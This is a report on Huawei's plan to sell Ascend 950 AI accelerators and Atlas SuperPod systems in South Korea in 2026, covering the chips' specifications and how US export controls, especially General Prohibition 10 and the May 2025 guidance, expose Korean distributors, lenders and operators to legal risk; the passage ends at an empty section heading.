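# Huawei's Ascend 950 AI systems in South Korea: US export controls, alliance politics and the response of Korean buyers

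## What Huawei is offering in South Korea

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips, plans to sell its Ascend 950 series of AI chips in South Korea, along with the Atlas SuperPod, a system that links many of those chips so that they work as one computer. Its main competitor is Nvidia, the US chip designer, which has 80 to 90 per cent of the market for such chips, according to *통신 장비 진입 전략과 유사…화웨이 AI 칩 '가격' 앞세워 빈틈 공략* (2026), an analysis in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews. South Korea is a US ally, and the US government has warned in guidance that using Huawei's chips anywhere may break American export law, so Korean buyers have to consider the legal risk as well as the product.

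The chips are AI accelerators, built for the arithmetic that AI models need, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), while Huawei calls its own neural processing units (NPUs). Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the results improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. In both cases the chip can only calculate as fast as numbers reach it, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, right beside the processor.

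An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go to particular countries, companies or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of these controls for commercial technology. BIS also applies them to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so they can apply to a Chinese chip in a Korean data centre.

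### From a press conference to a sales plan

Huawei presented the Ascend 950 in September 2025 at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai. On 26 December 2025, Balian (also spelled Valian) Wang, the chief executive of Huawei Korea, told a press conference in Seoul that the company would launch AI computing cards and data-centre products in Korea in 2026. Wang wanted to give Korean companies "a second option beyond Nvidia", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year*.

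Wang also said Huawei would sell clusters (groups of linked machines), not individual chips. Because Huawei could integrate and service the equipment itself, Wang thought it might not need partner companies for supply and sales. 남궁 (2025), in *화웨이코리아 “AI반도체 '어센드 950' 출시 기대*, reported, citing Huawei Korea, that the company was already discussing cluster supply with some Korean firms. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 2026 Ascend 950 Sales in South Korea*, a summary of Korean press coverage, also mentions a planned launch in Malaysia. The Korean outlet MTN interpreted the plans to sell abroad as a sign that Huawei, until then focused on its home market, now had enough chips to export.

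In March 2026 Huawei took the Atlas 950 SuperPod to Mobile World Congress, the telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Its press release described the event as the system's debut on the global market (Huawei, 2026). Li, in *Huawei takes 8,192-chip Atlas 950 global*, also called it the first overseas showcase. Four months later Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, announced the system's "first" public display, at an AI conference in Shanghai. The two descriptions seem to conflict, unless Huawei showed less than the full system in Barcelona. Either way, Huawei was marketing the system outside China by March, which is the relevant point for Korea.

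Huawei Korea then gathered its Korean partners in Seoul on 20 May. It presented its plans for AI data centres, storage and networks and named a deeper "partner ecosystem" as a core strategy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Korea Unveils Digital Infrastructure Vision for the AI Era*. In December, by contrast, Wang had said that partners might be unnecessary.

*화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장* (정, 2026), an ETNews report citing industry sources, gave the most detailed account of the sales plan on 1 July 2026. According to the report, Huawei Korea aimed to launch the Ascend chips and the Atlas 950 SuperPod in the fourth quarter. It had completed contracts with distributors, begun technical training and started work on pricing, and was considering a separate brand name for the Korean market. 정 reported that Huawei had chosen two distributors, including SK Shieldus, a Korean security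 company that already sold Huawei products.

Tom's Hardware's *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* names the other distributor as Hansol PNS, citing the ETNews report. Hansol PNS is a plausible choice because the company, an IT services affiliate of the Hansol Group, had earlier signed an agreement to distribute Huawei's storage and network products in Korea, according to Oh's *Korea Huawei Partners with Hansol PNS to Supply Enterprise Products*. Venture Square's *Hansol PNS wins Huawei's 'Best Technology and Education Support Partner Award'* reports that Huawei also gave the company a prize for technical support and training at its 2025 partner summit.

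Huawei itself announced its intention to launch in Korea in 2026, its preference for clusters and its talks with Korean firms, and it published the technical specifications. The fourth-quarter date, the two distributors, the price planning and the possible local brand come from unnamed industry sources in ETNews. Much of the later coverage does not confirm these details independently. Tom's Hardware and TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 4Q26 Korea Launch of Ascend AI Chips* retell the ETNews report, and Sina's *华为计划2026Q4进军韩国AI芯片市场* (2026), which circulated in China, retells Tom's Hardware.

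The July account also differs on two points from what Wang said in December. Huawei now had distributors, and 정 expected it to supply single chips as well as complete SuperPods. Huawei may have changed its plans, or it may intend to negotiate the largest systems directly and leave cards and servers to the distributors. Either way, the distributors matter for the legal questions because their appointment puts Korean companies in the chain of sale.

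### The two chips

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which use the same die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating) but have different memory around it. The figures below come from *Huawei Connect 2025*, an account of the Shanghai conference by the research firm Forrester, and the names of the memory types come from Sina. A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. FP8 and FP4 are eight-bit and four-bit number formats, and arithmetic is faster but less precise in shorter formats.

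| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Inference (reading the prompt), recommendation systems | Training, inference (writing the answer) |
| Computing speed, FP8 | 1 petaflop | 1 petaflop |
| Computing speed, FP4 | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Memory | 128 GB, HiBL 1.0 | 144 GB, HiZQ 2.0 |
| Memory speed | 1.6 TB per second | 4 TB per second |
| Link to other chips | 2 TB per second | 2 TB per second |
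| Release as planned in 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

The two chips have different memory because a language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. The chip can apply each parameter it fetches to every word of the prompt at once, so calculation speed limits this stage. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer piece by piece. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for each piece, so memory speed is the limit. Dividing capacity by speed in the table gives 80 milliseconds for the 950PR to read its entire memory once and 36 for the 950DT. A model that filled one chip's memory and used all its parameters for every piece of text could therefore write at most about 12 pieces per second for a single user on the 950PR and about 28 on the 950DT. The 950PR's cheaper memory is a sensible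 way to save money on prefill, but it slows decode.

The 950PR went into mass production in April 2026, according to 정, slightly behind the original plan. The 950DT was running ahead of plan. In June, TrendForce reported that, according to a Huawei vice-president, the company would deploy it on its own cloud service in August. That would not yet make the chip available to Korean customers, and ETNews still expected both versions in Korea in the fourth quarter.

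Huawei developed the HiBL and HiZQ memory itself because US export controls restrict its supply of HBM, of which the Korean company SK Hynix is a leading producer. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei assembles the stacks from memory dies that it obtains from foreign sources, so it is more self-reliant in design and assembly than in the silicon. The memory's performance remains uncertain. Financial News' *Huawei Considers Launching AI Accelerators in Korea* (2025) noted that Huawei had not disclosed the exact specifications and cited an estimate that placed the memory between HBM3E and HBM4, the fifth and sixth generations of standard HBM.

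### Why Huawei sells clusters

*China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a single Ascend chip has only about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, acknowledged to the same outlet, Yicai, that one Ascend chip lags Nvidia's, but said the company was confident in its products when many chips are joined together. Selling clusters is thus partly a way for Huawei to compete where the weakness of the single chip matters less.

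Joined chips have to exchange intermediate results and cannot always calculate while they wait. Brandon Wu, Huawei's chief technology officer for the Asia-Pacific region, described the effect on 7 October 2026 at AI Festa, a trade event in Seoul. *100조 파라미터 시대…화웨이, 수천개 칩 '한 대처럼' 묶는다* (박, 2026) reports him as saying that with a model of 10 trillion parameters on 100,000 cards, the hardware spends only 44 per cent of its time computing and the rest communicating.

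Huawei designed the SuperPod to reduce this loss. Its chips communicate over UnifiedBus, Huawei's own connection technology, and all parts of the system use the same protocol, so they spend no time translating between protocols. The memory of all the chips also shares a single set of addresses, so one chip can read another's memory much as it reads its own. In a conventional cluster, the chip would have to send a message across a network to get the data.

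Wu told the Seoul audience that 50,000 cards in SuperPods achieve three times the performance of a traditional system. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) gives a similar factor, 2.75, from a Huawei laboratory simulation that compared a 100,000-card cluster made of SuperPods with about 4,000 cards each to one made of eight-card servers. Wu's figure of 44 per cent implies that the same hardware would work only about 2.3 times as fast (1 divided by 0.44) even if communication took no time, so a threefold gain must include other improvements or start from a worse baseline. A Korean buyer with a few hundred chips would probably gain much less, because small clusters lose less time to communication.

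Huawei also wants to sell the equipment around the chips. The package includes storage because a model in use keeps a working record of each conversation, called the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Wu spoke of caches of at least a petabyte (a thousand terabytes), too much to hold in HBM, and presented the OceanStor M900, a storage system that can extend to 64 petabytes. Programs use the Ascend chips through Huawei's CANN software, as they use Nvidia's chips through CUDA. Huawei has published CANN as open source and supports PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used tools for building and running models, so developers who use those tools need to write less code for the chip itself.

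Wang presented this integration as Huawei's particular advantage. ETNews pointed out that a company that buys a whole cluster becomes more dependent on Huawei than one that buys cards, and may find it hard to switch suppliers. Forrester found that the components can run independently but that Huawei has optimised them for use together, so a buyer who mixes suppliers to avoid this dependence would lose part of the advantage Huawei advertises.

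### 1,024 chips or 8,192

Sources give different sizes for the Atlas 950. In Barcelona Huawei advertised a system of up to 8,192 NPUs, and ETNews repeated the number in its report on the Korean launch. However, Zhang and colleagues report that on 13 July 2026 Huawei's website described a 1,024-card system with 1 exaflop (a thousand petaflops) of FP8 computing power. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also gave the lower number in September, reporting in *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) that the next model, the Atlas 960, raised the maximum from 1,024 cards to 4,096.

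The system that Huawei described in July has 1,024 cards with one chip each, an eighth of the 8,192 chips advertised in March. At 1 petaflop per chip, 1,024 chips give about 1 exaflop, which is the figure on Huawei's website. With eight chips per card, the system would give about 8 exaflops. The memory figures also support one chip per card. Huawei gave the July system a shared address space of 256 terabytes, which is enough for the memory of 1,024 950DT chips (about 147 terabytes) but not for that of 8,192 (nearly 1,200 terabytes).

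Most likely, 8,192 cards is the design's maximum and 1,024 is the largest single system Huawei had ready by the summer. Sina describes the Atlas 950 as expandable in steps of 64 cards up to 8,192, which would allow both sizes. The specifications of its successor, the Atlas 960, support this reading. Caijing reports that the Atlas 960 reaches up to 8 exaflops with 4,096 cards, as much as an Atlas 950 would with 8,192. If the larger Atlas 950 had been on sale, the new model would not have increased the computing power of a single SuperPod. Huawei has also scaled back the Atlas 960, which it had announced in 2025 with around 15,000 chips, as 남궁 reported. Customers who want more computing power can connect several SuperPods into a larger cluster.

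Huawei's presentation in Seoul did not reflect the smaller number. In October, Wu still described the Atlas 950 as a liquid-cooled system that joins thousands of accelerators. A Korean buyer would be wise to treat 8,192 accelerators as a design limit and ask for a working example before paying for a system with more than 1,024.

Huawei also offers smaller systems for customers who do not need a machine of this kind. In Barcelona it also showed the Atlas 850E. Forrester describes the Atlas 850, announced in 2025, as an air-cooled server with eight Ascend chips, and says customers can join up to 128 of these servers into a SuperPod of 1,024 chips. That SuperPod would have as many chips as the Atlas 950 that Huawei described in July, but it should be easier to install in an existing server room because it does not use liquid cooling. The Atlas 350 is smaller still. It is a card with one 950PR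 chip that fits into an ordinary server and works alone or in groups of two or four. Of the Ascend products that SK Shieldus and Hansol PNS might sell, these smaller ones are the closest to the storage and network equipment that Hansol PNS already handles.

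## How US export law reaches a Chinese chip in a Korean data centre

US law can apply when a Korean company buys an Ascend server from a Korean distributor, even though the company exports nothing and may never deal with an American. This is because American export controls apply to goods as well as people. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, an item can be "subject to the EAR" even when it is outside the US and held by a foreign company or person.

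The American case against such a purchase starts from the premise that Huawei's AI chips come under the EAR, because they were probably designed or made with American software or machinery. Since Huawei is also on a US list of restricted companies, it and its manufacturer needed licences, and BIS presumes that they had none. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) then forbids anyone else who knows of the violation to buy, use, finance or service the chips. GP10 would not apply if the chips were outside the EAR or if their makers had the licences.

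### Huawei on the Entity List

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019. Anyone supplying an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) now needs a licence if Huawei is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications, except those for items that support telecoms equipment below the 5G level, which it reviews case by case, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List*, a set of official answers from March 2022.

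Those roles do not include the seller, so the Entity List alone does not stop a Korean company from buying Huawei products, such as the storage and network equipment that Hansol PNS already distributes. But a distributor that sent a faulty accelerator back to Huawei for repair would be supplying a listed company, and would need a licence if the accelerator were subject to the EAR.

In September 2025, BIS also issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would affect any Huawei subsidiary that the list does not name. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

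### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule brings a Chinese chip from a Chinese factory under the EAR, even though the chip is not an American export in the ordinary sense. The rule has several versions, and all of them start with how the item was made, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* explains. A foreign item qualifies if it is the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. A chip design produced with American design software is an example. An item also qualifies if it comes from a plant that is itself the product of specified American technology, or if a "major component" of the plant is.

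The second route is very broad because a major component means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine built on American technology can therefore bring a factory's output within the rule. The machine does not have to come from the United States, and it does not matter whether the factory bought it legally, because the test concerns the technology behind the machine. Few advanced factories could show that they use no American tools, since American companies are among the leading suppliers of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip.

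Each version of the rule then adds a condition about the recipient or the destination. The Entity List version covers products of every kind, including unfinished wafers, when the supplier knows that certain listed companies will buy, order or use them. BIS marks these companies with a footnote in the list and has marked Huawei since 2020. A factory that uses American tools to make a die for Huawei therefore needs a licence to deliver it, even if both companies are Chinese and the die never leaves China.

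The advanced computing version applies to powerful chips and the technology for making them. It expressly includes technology that a company headquartered in China develops to produce a mask, wafer or die. Huawei's own design files can therefore be subject to US law if its engineers used American software to create them.

For finished chips, the November 2024 text limited this version to certain destinations, not including South Korea, and to transactions involving companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS later extended it worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the US law firm, reports that a rule of 19 November 2026 kept that scope. The worldwide scope makes it harder for a Korean owner to argue that an Ascend chip leaves the EAR once it belongs to a non-Chinese company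 in Korea.

Even so, an item subject to the EAR does not need a licence every time it is shipped. The November rule requires one for advanced chips going to certain country groups, which do not include South Korea, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A shipment to Malaysia, where Huawei also planned a launch, would therefore appear to need a licence. For the chips going to Seoul, the main legal problem, and the basis of BIS's case, is what probably happened earlier, when Huawei sent its design to the factory and the factory sent back the chips.

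### The performance threshold

The advanced computing controls apply to chips in category 3A090 of the US control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the category by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers usually count it as two operations, hence the factor of 2. In practice, one can multiply the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

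A chip falls under 3A090.a, the main part of the category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. For comparison, Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992. The next paragraph, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful chips.

Huawei gives the same computing speeds for both versions of the Ascend 950. The Atlas 350 card is somewhat slower, at 1.56 petaflops in FP4, according to *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* in Tom's Hardware.

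| Product and number format | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR or 950DT, FP8 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 950PR or 950DT, FP4 | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| Atlas 350 card, FP4 | 1,560 | 4 | 6,240 |

All three results are well above 4,800. To get below that threshold, Huawei would have to cut the chip's FP8 speed by more than 40 per cent, and the density test might still apply. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need a die larger than about 810 square millimetres to keep its density below 5.92, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the largest die anyone can make is about 850 square millimetres. The formula does not include memory, so the difference between the 950PR and the 950DT does not affect the result.

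### General Prohibition 10

The rules described so far apply to those who send the design or the chip from one company to another. GP10 also applies to anyone who handles the chip afterwards. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, nobody may sell, transfer, finance, order, buy, store, use, transport or service an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it.

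The listed activities cover most of the companies in a Korean project, including the distributor that sells the hardware, the bank that finances it, the data-centre operator that stores and uses it, and the contractor that services it. A parallel provision on violations, elsewhere in the Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, also covers negotiations that facilitate any of these activities, so contract talks could raise the question of a violation before any hardware arrives. Because the ban includes use, a company that learned of a violation only after buying the hardware could not simply keep using it.

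The EAR's licence exceptions let exporters proceed without an individual application, but none of them applies to GP10. A company that wants to go ahead needs specific permission from BIS.

Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that a person can have "knowledge" of a violation under the EAR without being certain of it. Being aware of a high probability that it has occurred is enough. Lichtenbaum, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, previously ran export administration at the US Commerce Department.

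For most of its history GP10 had a modest role. It required a company that discovered and reported its own illegal export to leave the goods alone until BIS gave permission. BIS also applied GP10 to supply chains. In its 2022 answers, BIS said that a manufacturer building a product for Huawei from foreign components covered by the Entity List rule must get a licence or confirm that the component supplier has one. If it does neither, GP10 applies.

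Russia's invasion of Ukraine led BIS to use GP10 more widely. From March 2022 it published lists of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of the EAR. Any company that then refuelled or repaired a listed aircraft could no longer claim ignorance, because BIS had in effect supplied the knowledge that GP10 requires. Lichtenbaum notes that BIS did this for a whole industry at once.

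### The guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did the same for Chinese AI chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers every chip that meets the 3A090 parameters and was developed or produced by a company that is located or headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or has its ultimate parent there. A chip designed by a Chinese company is covered even if a factory outside China makes it.

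BIS reasoned that such chips are likely to be subject to the EAR, because their makers probably used American design software, American-derived equipment or both. It therefore saw a "high probability" that the makers needed a licence at one or more points: when the designer sent its files to the factory, when the factory sent the chips to the designer or seller, or when a listed company such as Huawei took part. Unless BIS had granted those licences, a violation had probably occurred. Under the EAR, awareness of a "high probability" counts as knowledge, so in BIS's view a company that has read and accepts the guidance has the knowledge that GP10 requires.

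BIS named three chips to which the presumption applies: Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It called the list illustrative and promised to update it as needed. It added that GP10 also applies to boards, servers and assemblies, listed or not, whenever a person knows of a violation.

BIS says a company that wants to deal in a Chinese chip of this class should first ask its supplier to confirm that two transfers were authorised. The first is the transfer of the production technology from the designer to the factory, and the second is the transfer of the chip from the factory to the designer or another supplier. So a Korean buyer of an Ascend chip would need evidence of dealings between Huawei and its manufacturer that involved neither the buyer nor the Korean distributor.

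As its one exception, BIS will not take action against a party that obtains a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, "such as destructive testing", to find out what an individual chip can do. A Korean laboratory could presumably buy an Ascend card to measure it or take it apart. A commercial trial is harder to fit within the exception. A company that runs its own AI service on a borrowed Ascend server for three months, to decide whether to buy more, is arguably not using the chips "solely" for evaluation, and it is testing a system rather than an individual chip.

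In the press release accompanying the guidance, BIS originally announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. In the guidance itself, it wrote that use "risks violating" them, and it soon revised the press release to refer to a risk as well. Both documents address companies outside the United States, so the revision did not reduce the territorial reach. BIS could hardly have supported its original claim of certainty, since whether a given chip violates the EAR depends on how it was made and which licences existed.

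### Whether the Ascend 950 is covered

BIS did not name the Ascend 950 in May 2025, four months before Huawei presented it, but a chip does not have to be named if it fits the general description. The 950 fits because its TPP of 8,000 meets the 3A090 parameters and its developer, Huawei, has its headquarters in Shenzhen. The presumption therefore applies to both versions of the chip, and to the Atlas cards, servers and SuperPods that contain them.

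Law firms read the guidance in broadly the same way. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) treats the three named chips as examples of a larger group, and the firm expected BIS to name more. Freshfields' *BIS guidance targets PRC advanced computing integrated circuits* concludes that the guidance effectively requires a licence for any use of such chips.

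The presumption would no longer apply if Huawei and its manufacturer had BIS licences for the 950. That is very unlikely, because BIS reviews such licence applications with a presumption of denial. A Korean company could also ask BIS directly for permission to buy, but approval would help Huawei win an export market.

### Where the dies come from

Whether the presumption is true of the 950 depends on who made its parts and with which tools. Public sources do not establish either for the logic die, the part that does the calculating. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is the most likely manufacturer, because it already makes Huawei's advanced phone processors. SMIC installed many American tools before Washington restricted their sale. If it makes the 950 on lines with such tools, the die falls under the foreign direct product rule, and SMIC needed a licence to deliver it to Huawei.

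Press and industry reports traced many of the logic dies in Huawei's older 910 series to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had made them for another customer without knowing they would go to Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a study of a system with 384 Ascend 910C chips, describes an "aggressive skirting of the export controls" alongside domestic production. BIS therefore had specific grounds for suspicion when it named the 910C. For the 950, it would have to rely on the more general argument that nobody in China can yet make such a chip without American technology.

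That argument is strong today but could weaken. If Huawei designed a chip with Chinese software, and a factory made and tested it without any essential equipment that was American or derived from American technology, the rule would not cover the chip, however powerful it was. Chinese toolmakers are working towards such a production line. Huawei has not shown that the 950 comes from one, and the standard is hard to meet because it also covers test equipment.

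Huawei designed the memory stacks, but that does not establish who made the memory dies inside them. If the dies come from abroad, the most likely makers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, which produce most of the world's DRAM, the type of memory in such stacks. All three use American equipment. The Entity List version of the rule also covers less advanced chips, so even an ordinary memory die would need a licence if the supplier knew it was going to Huawei. If the manufacturer sold the die to a trading company without knowing it was bound for Huawei, whoever knowingly passed it on would be the violator.

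A covered part does not automatically bring the whole product under the EAR, and BIS states in its 2022 answers that the larger product needs its own assessment. But the part itself remains covered, and anyone who uses an accelerator also uses its memory. The two confirmations that BIS recommends in the guidance concern only the 3A090 chip. A careful buyer would also need an answer about the memory, even if Huawei could prove that the logic die was free of American technology.

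### The dispute over legal force

The guidance is not a regulation. BIS did not add it to the EAR, so a company can violate GP10 or another binding rule but not the guidance itself. In an enforcement case, BIS would ordinarily have to prove that the chip was subject to the EAR, that someone had committed a violation in connection with it, and that the accused company knew. The guidance would mainly help BIS prove knowledge, since a statement that violations are likely does not establish that one occurred.

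In practice the burden of proof may fall largely on the company. Lichtenbaum expects a firm may be found liable if it dealt in such a chip and cannot show that BIS authorised its production. Crowell's lawyers believe a company can rebut the presumption, but only with difficulty. The buyer would need to know which software Huawei's engineers used, which factory made the die and which machines that factory had. Huawei has good reason to keep this secret, because Washington could use a document that cleared one buyer to identify which suppliers to target next.

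There is also disagreement about whether GP10 covers companies that never handle the chip themselves. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups they would see a GP10 issue in most activities connected to a covered chip. Their examples included supplying any item that a third party will build into a server with such a chip, and updating software that supports the chip's use. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, since a company that supplies a power unit for the server, for example, arguably does not use or service the chip. BIS had not put this reading into the guidance. If it is right, the prohibition could apply to Korean component makers and software companies, and not only to those who buy, run, finance, move or maintain Ascend hardware.

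The most contentious part of the rules internationally is their application to non-US companies, which BIS justifies on the theory that its authority follows the item. Crowell points out that the guidance requires no connection with the United States beyond the foreign direct product rule itself. If a Korean company buys a Chinese chip from a Korean distributor and pays in won, the American claim may therefore rest entirely on the software and machines used in China to produce the chip. Many governments consider such claims excessive, but a Korean company with American suppliers or customers can hardly ignore them.

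China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the guidance in May 2025 as an abuse of export controls and a breach of international law. It noted that BIS had softened the press release without changing the guidance, and warned that companies that help carry out the American measures may break Chinese law. The ministry objected mostly to the American claim of authority. It gave no evidence about how Huawei makes its chips, and a buyer would need such evidence to rebut the presumption.

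Winning the legal argument might not protect a Korean company. Crowell notes that BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List for acting against US security or foreign policy interests, even if the company has broken no American law. Crowell compares the effect to that of a secondary sanction, which penalises outsiders for dealing with a target.

### The position in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, BIS has neither withdrawn the guidance nor turned it into a regulation. In May 2026, Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on application of general prohibition 10* still listed the guidance as adopted and recorded no event after 13 May 2025. There is also no sign that BIS has added the Ascend 950 to the list in any of its promised updates.

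The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the largest change to the surrounding rules on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It amends ten parts of the EAR, but not part 736, which contains GP10. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing of advanced chips that BIS had never enforced. BIS had announced the end of that plan 18 months earlier, on the same day as the Huawei guidance, and until the formal rescission companies could not be sure which of its provisions still applied. The worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which matters most here, survived, according to Morrison Foerster.

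In the same period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a presumption into binding law for the factories that make and package chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise by specified means, and BIS reduced those means in November 2026. BIS has given buyers of finished Chinese chips no comparable procedure, so a Korean company that believes its Ascend servers are lawful has no prescribed way to prove it except the supplier's confirmation that BIS licensed their production.

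## What distributors, cloud operators and users risk

Suppose a Korean distributor buys an Atlas SuperPod from Huawei and sells it to a data centre owner. A bank lends the money, a contractor maintains the machine, a cloud operator rents out its capacity, and a software company pays to run a model on it. GP10, the American ban on dealing in goods after a known export violation, could apply to all six companies, but they would do different things with the chips and risk different losses.

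### The parties to one sale

The distributor carries out more of the acts listed in GP10 than anyone else. It orders, buys, stores, transports and sells the chips, and probably services them under warranty. It would also struggle to claim ignorance, since a company preparing to sell Ascend servers can expect customers to ask about the American guidance.

Of the two reported distributors, SK Shieldus has the more exposed owners. The Swedish investment firm EQT bought control of the company in 2023, and SK Square, an investment company of the SK Group, kept about a third. SK Square is also the largest shareholder of SK Hynix, which sells high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia and depends on American chipmaking equipment. A penalty against SK Shieldus would not automatically extend to SK Hynix. Even the affiliates rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended, covers companies owned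 by a firm on a US restricted list, not that firm's shareholders. But SK Square might still decide that a distributor's margin on Huawei servers does not justify friction with the US government. Hansol PNS belongs to the Hansol Group, best known for paper, and the same limit would protect its sister companies. For both distributors, the greater risk would be to their own supplies, since Korean security and IT services companies generally build their services on American software and servers.

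The data-centre owner buys and stores the machine, and perhaps operates it too. Its particular risk is being unable to dispose of it. GP10 also covers selling, transporting and disposing of an item, so an owner who learned of a violation after delivery could not lawfully resell the SuperPod, scrap it or return it to Huawei without a licence from BIS. The owner might have to leave the machine switched off and write off the whole price, even if BIS never opened a case. The position of a landlord who only rents space and power to someone else's servers is less certain, but the word "store" is broad enough that it might cover them.

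A cloud operator clearly uses the chips, because it runs them every day for paying customers. If it had to stop, it would owe those customers refunds or replacement capacity. It would probably also have many Nvidia chips, which would make it more vulnerable to American pressure than a company that runs only Ascend servers.

The software company that rents the capacity never handles the hardware, and lawyers have not settled whether it "uses" the chip. Its commercial risk is clearer, because a company that has adapted its programs to CANN, Huawei's software layer, would have to move them to other chips at short notice if the operator shut the service down.

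Banks are exposed because GP10 covers anyone who "finances" restricted items. A loan to buy a named SuperPod fits that word well, but a general credit line to a company that owns one does not, unless the bank knows what the money is for. BIS told banks in October 2024 that GP10 applies to them and encouraged them to check customers against its lists. Ascend servers are also poor collateral, because GP10 restricts the sale a bank would normally make after seizing them from a borrower in default. A lender that takes the guidance seriously should therefore value them at close to nothing, which would raise the buyer's borrowing costs.

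The words "otherwise service" cover maintenance contractors, and Crowell lists repair among the activities the guidance restricts. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials count even some software updates as servicing. A contractor that replaces failed cards clearly services the chips. One that maintains the liquid cooling of an Atlas 950 probably does too, because the chips cannot run without it, but an electrician who looks after the building's power supply could more plausibly argue that this is not servicing. For most contractors, a Huawei contract would be small compared with what they earn from maintaining American equipment.

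### Fines, prison and loss of export privileges

In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned of penalties "up to and including imprisonment, fines, loss of export privileges, or other restrictions". Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company or individual that wilfully violates the rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. In a civil case, BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department set the $374,474 figure in its January 2025 adjustment for inflation.

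In a civil case, BIS has to prove only the knowledge that GP10 requires, not wilfulness. The fine would be difficult to collect from a company with no American assets. The other two sanctions avoid this problem because they work through the company's suppliers.

A denial order bars a company from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR, and bars others from supplying it with such items or servicing those it has. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days, and renew it, without first holding a hearing. Placement on the Entity List is usually less absolute because suppliers may apply for a licence, although BIS can announce that it will presume denial. A listing is also easier to impose, because BIS does not need to show a violation.

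A denial order can do serious damage to a company. BIS activated one against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, after finding that ZTE had made false statements about an earlier export case. Within weeks, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations because it could not build its products without American parts. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow.

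### How the civil maximum grows with the order

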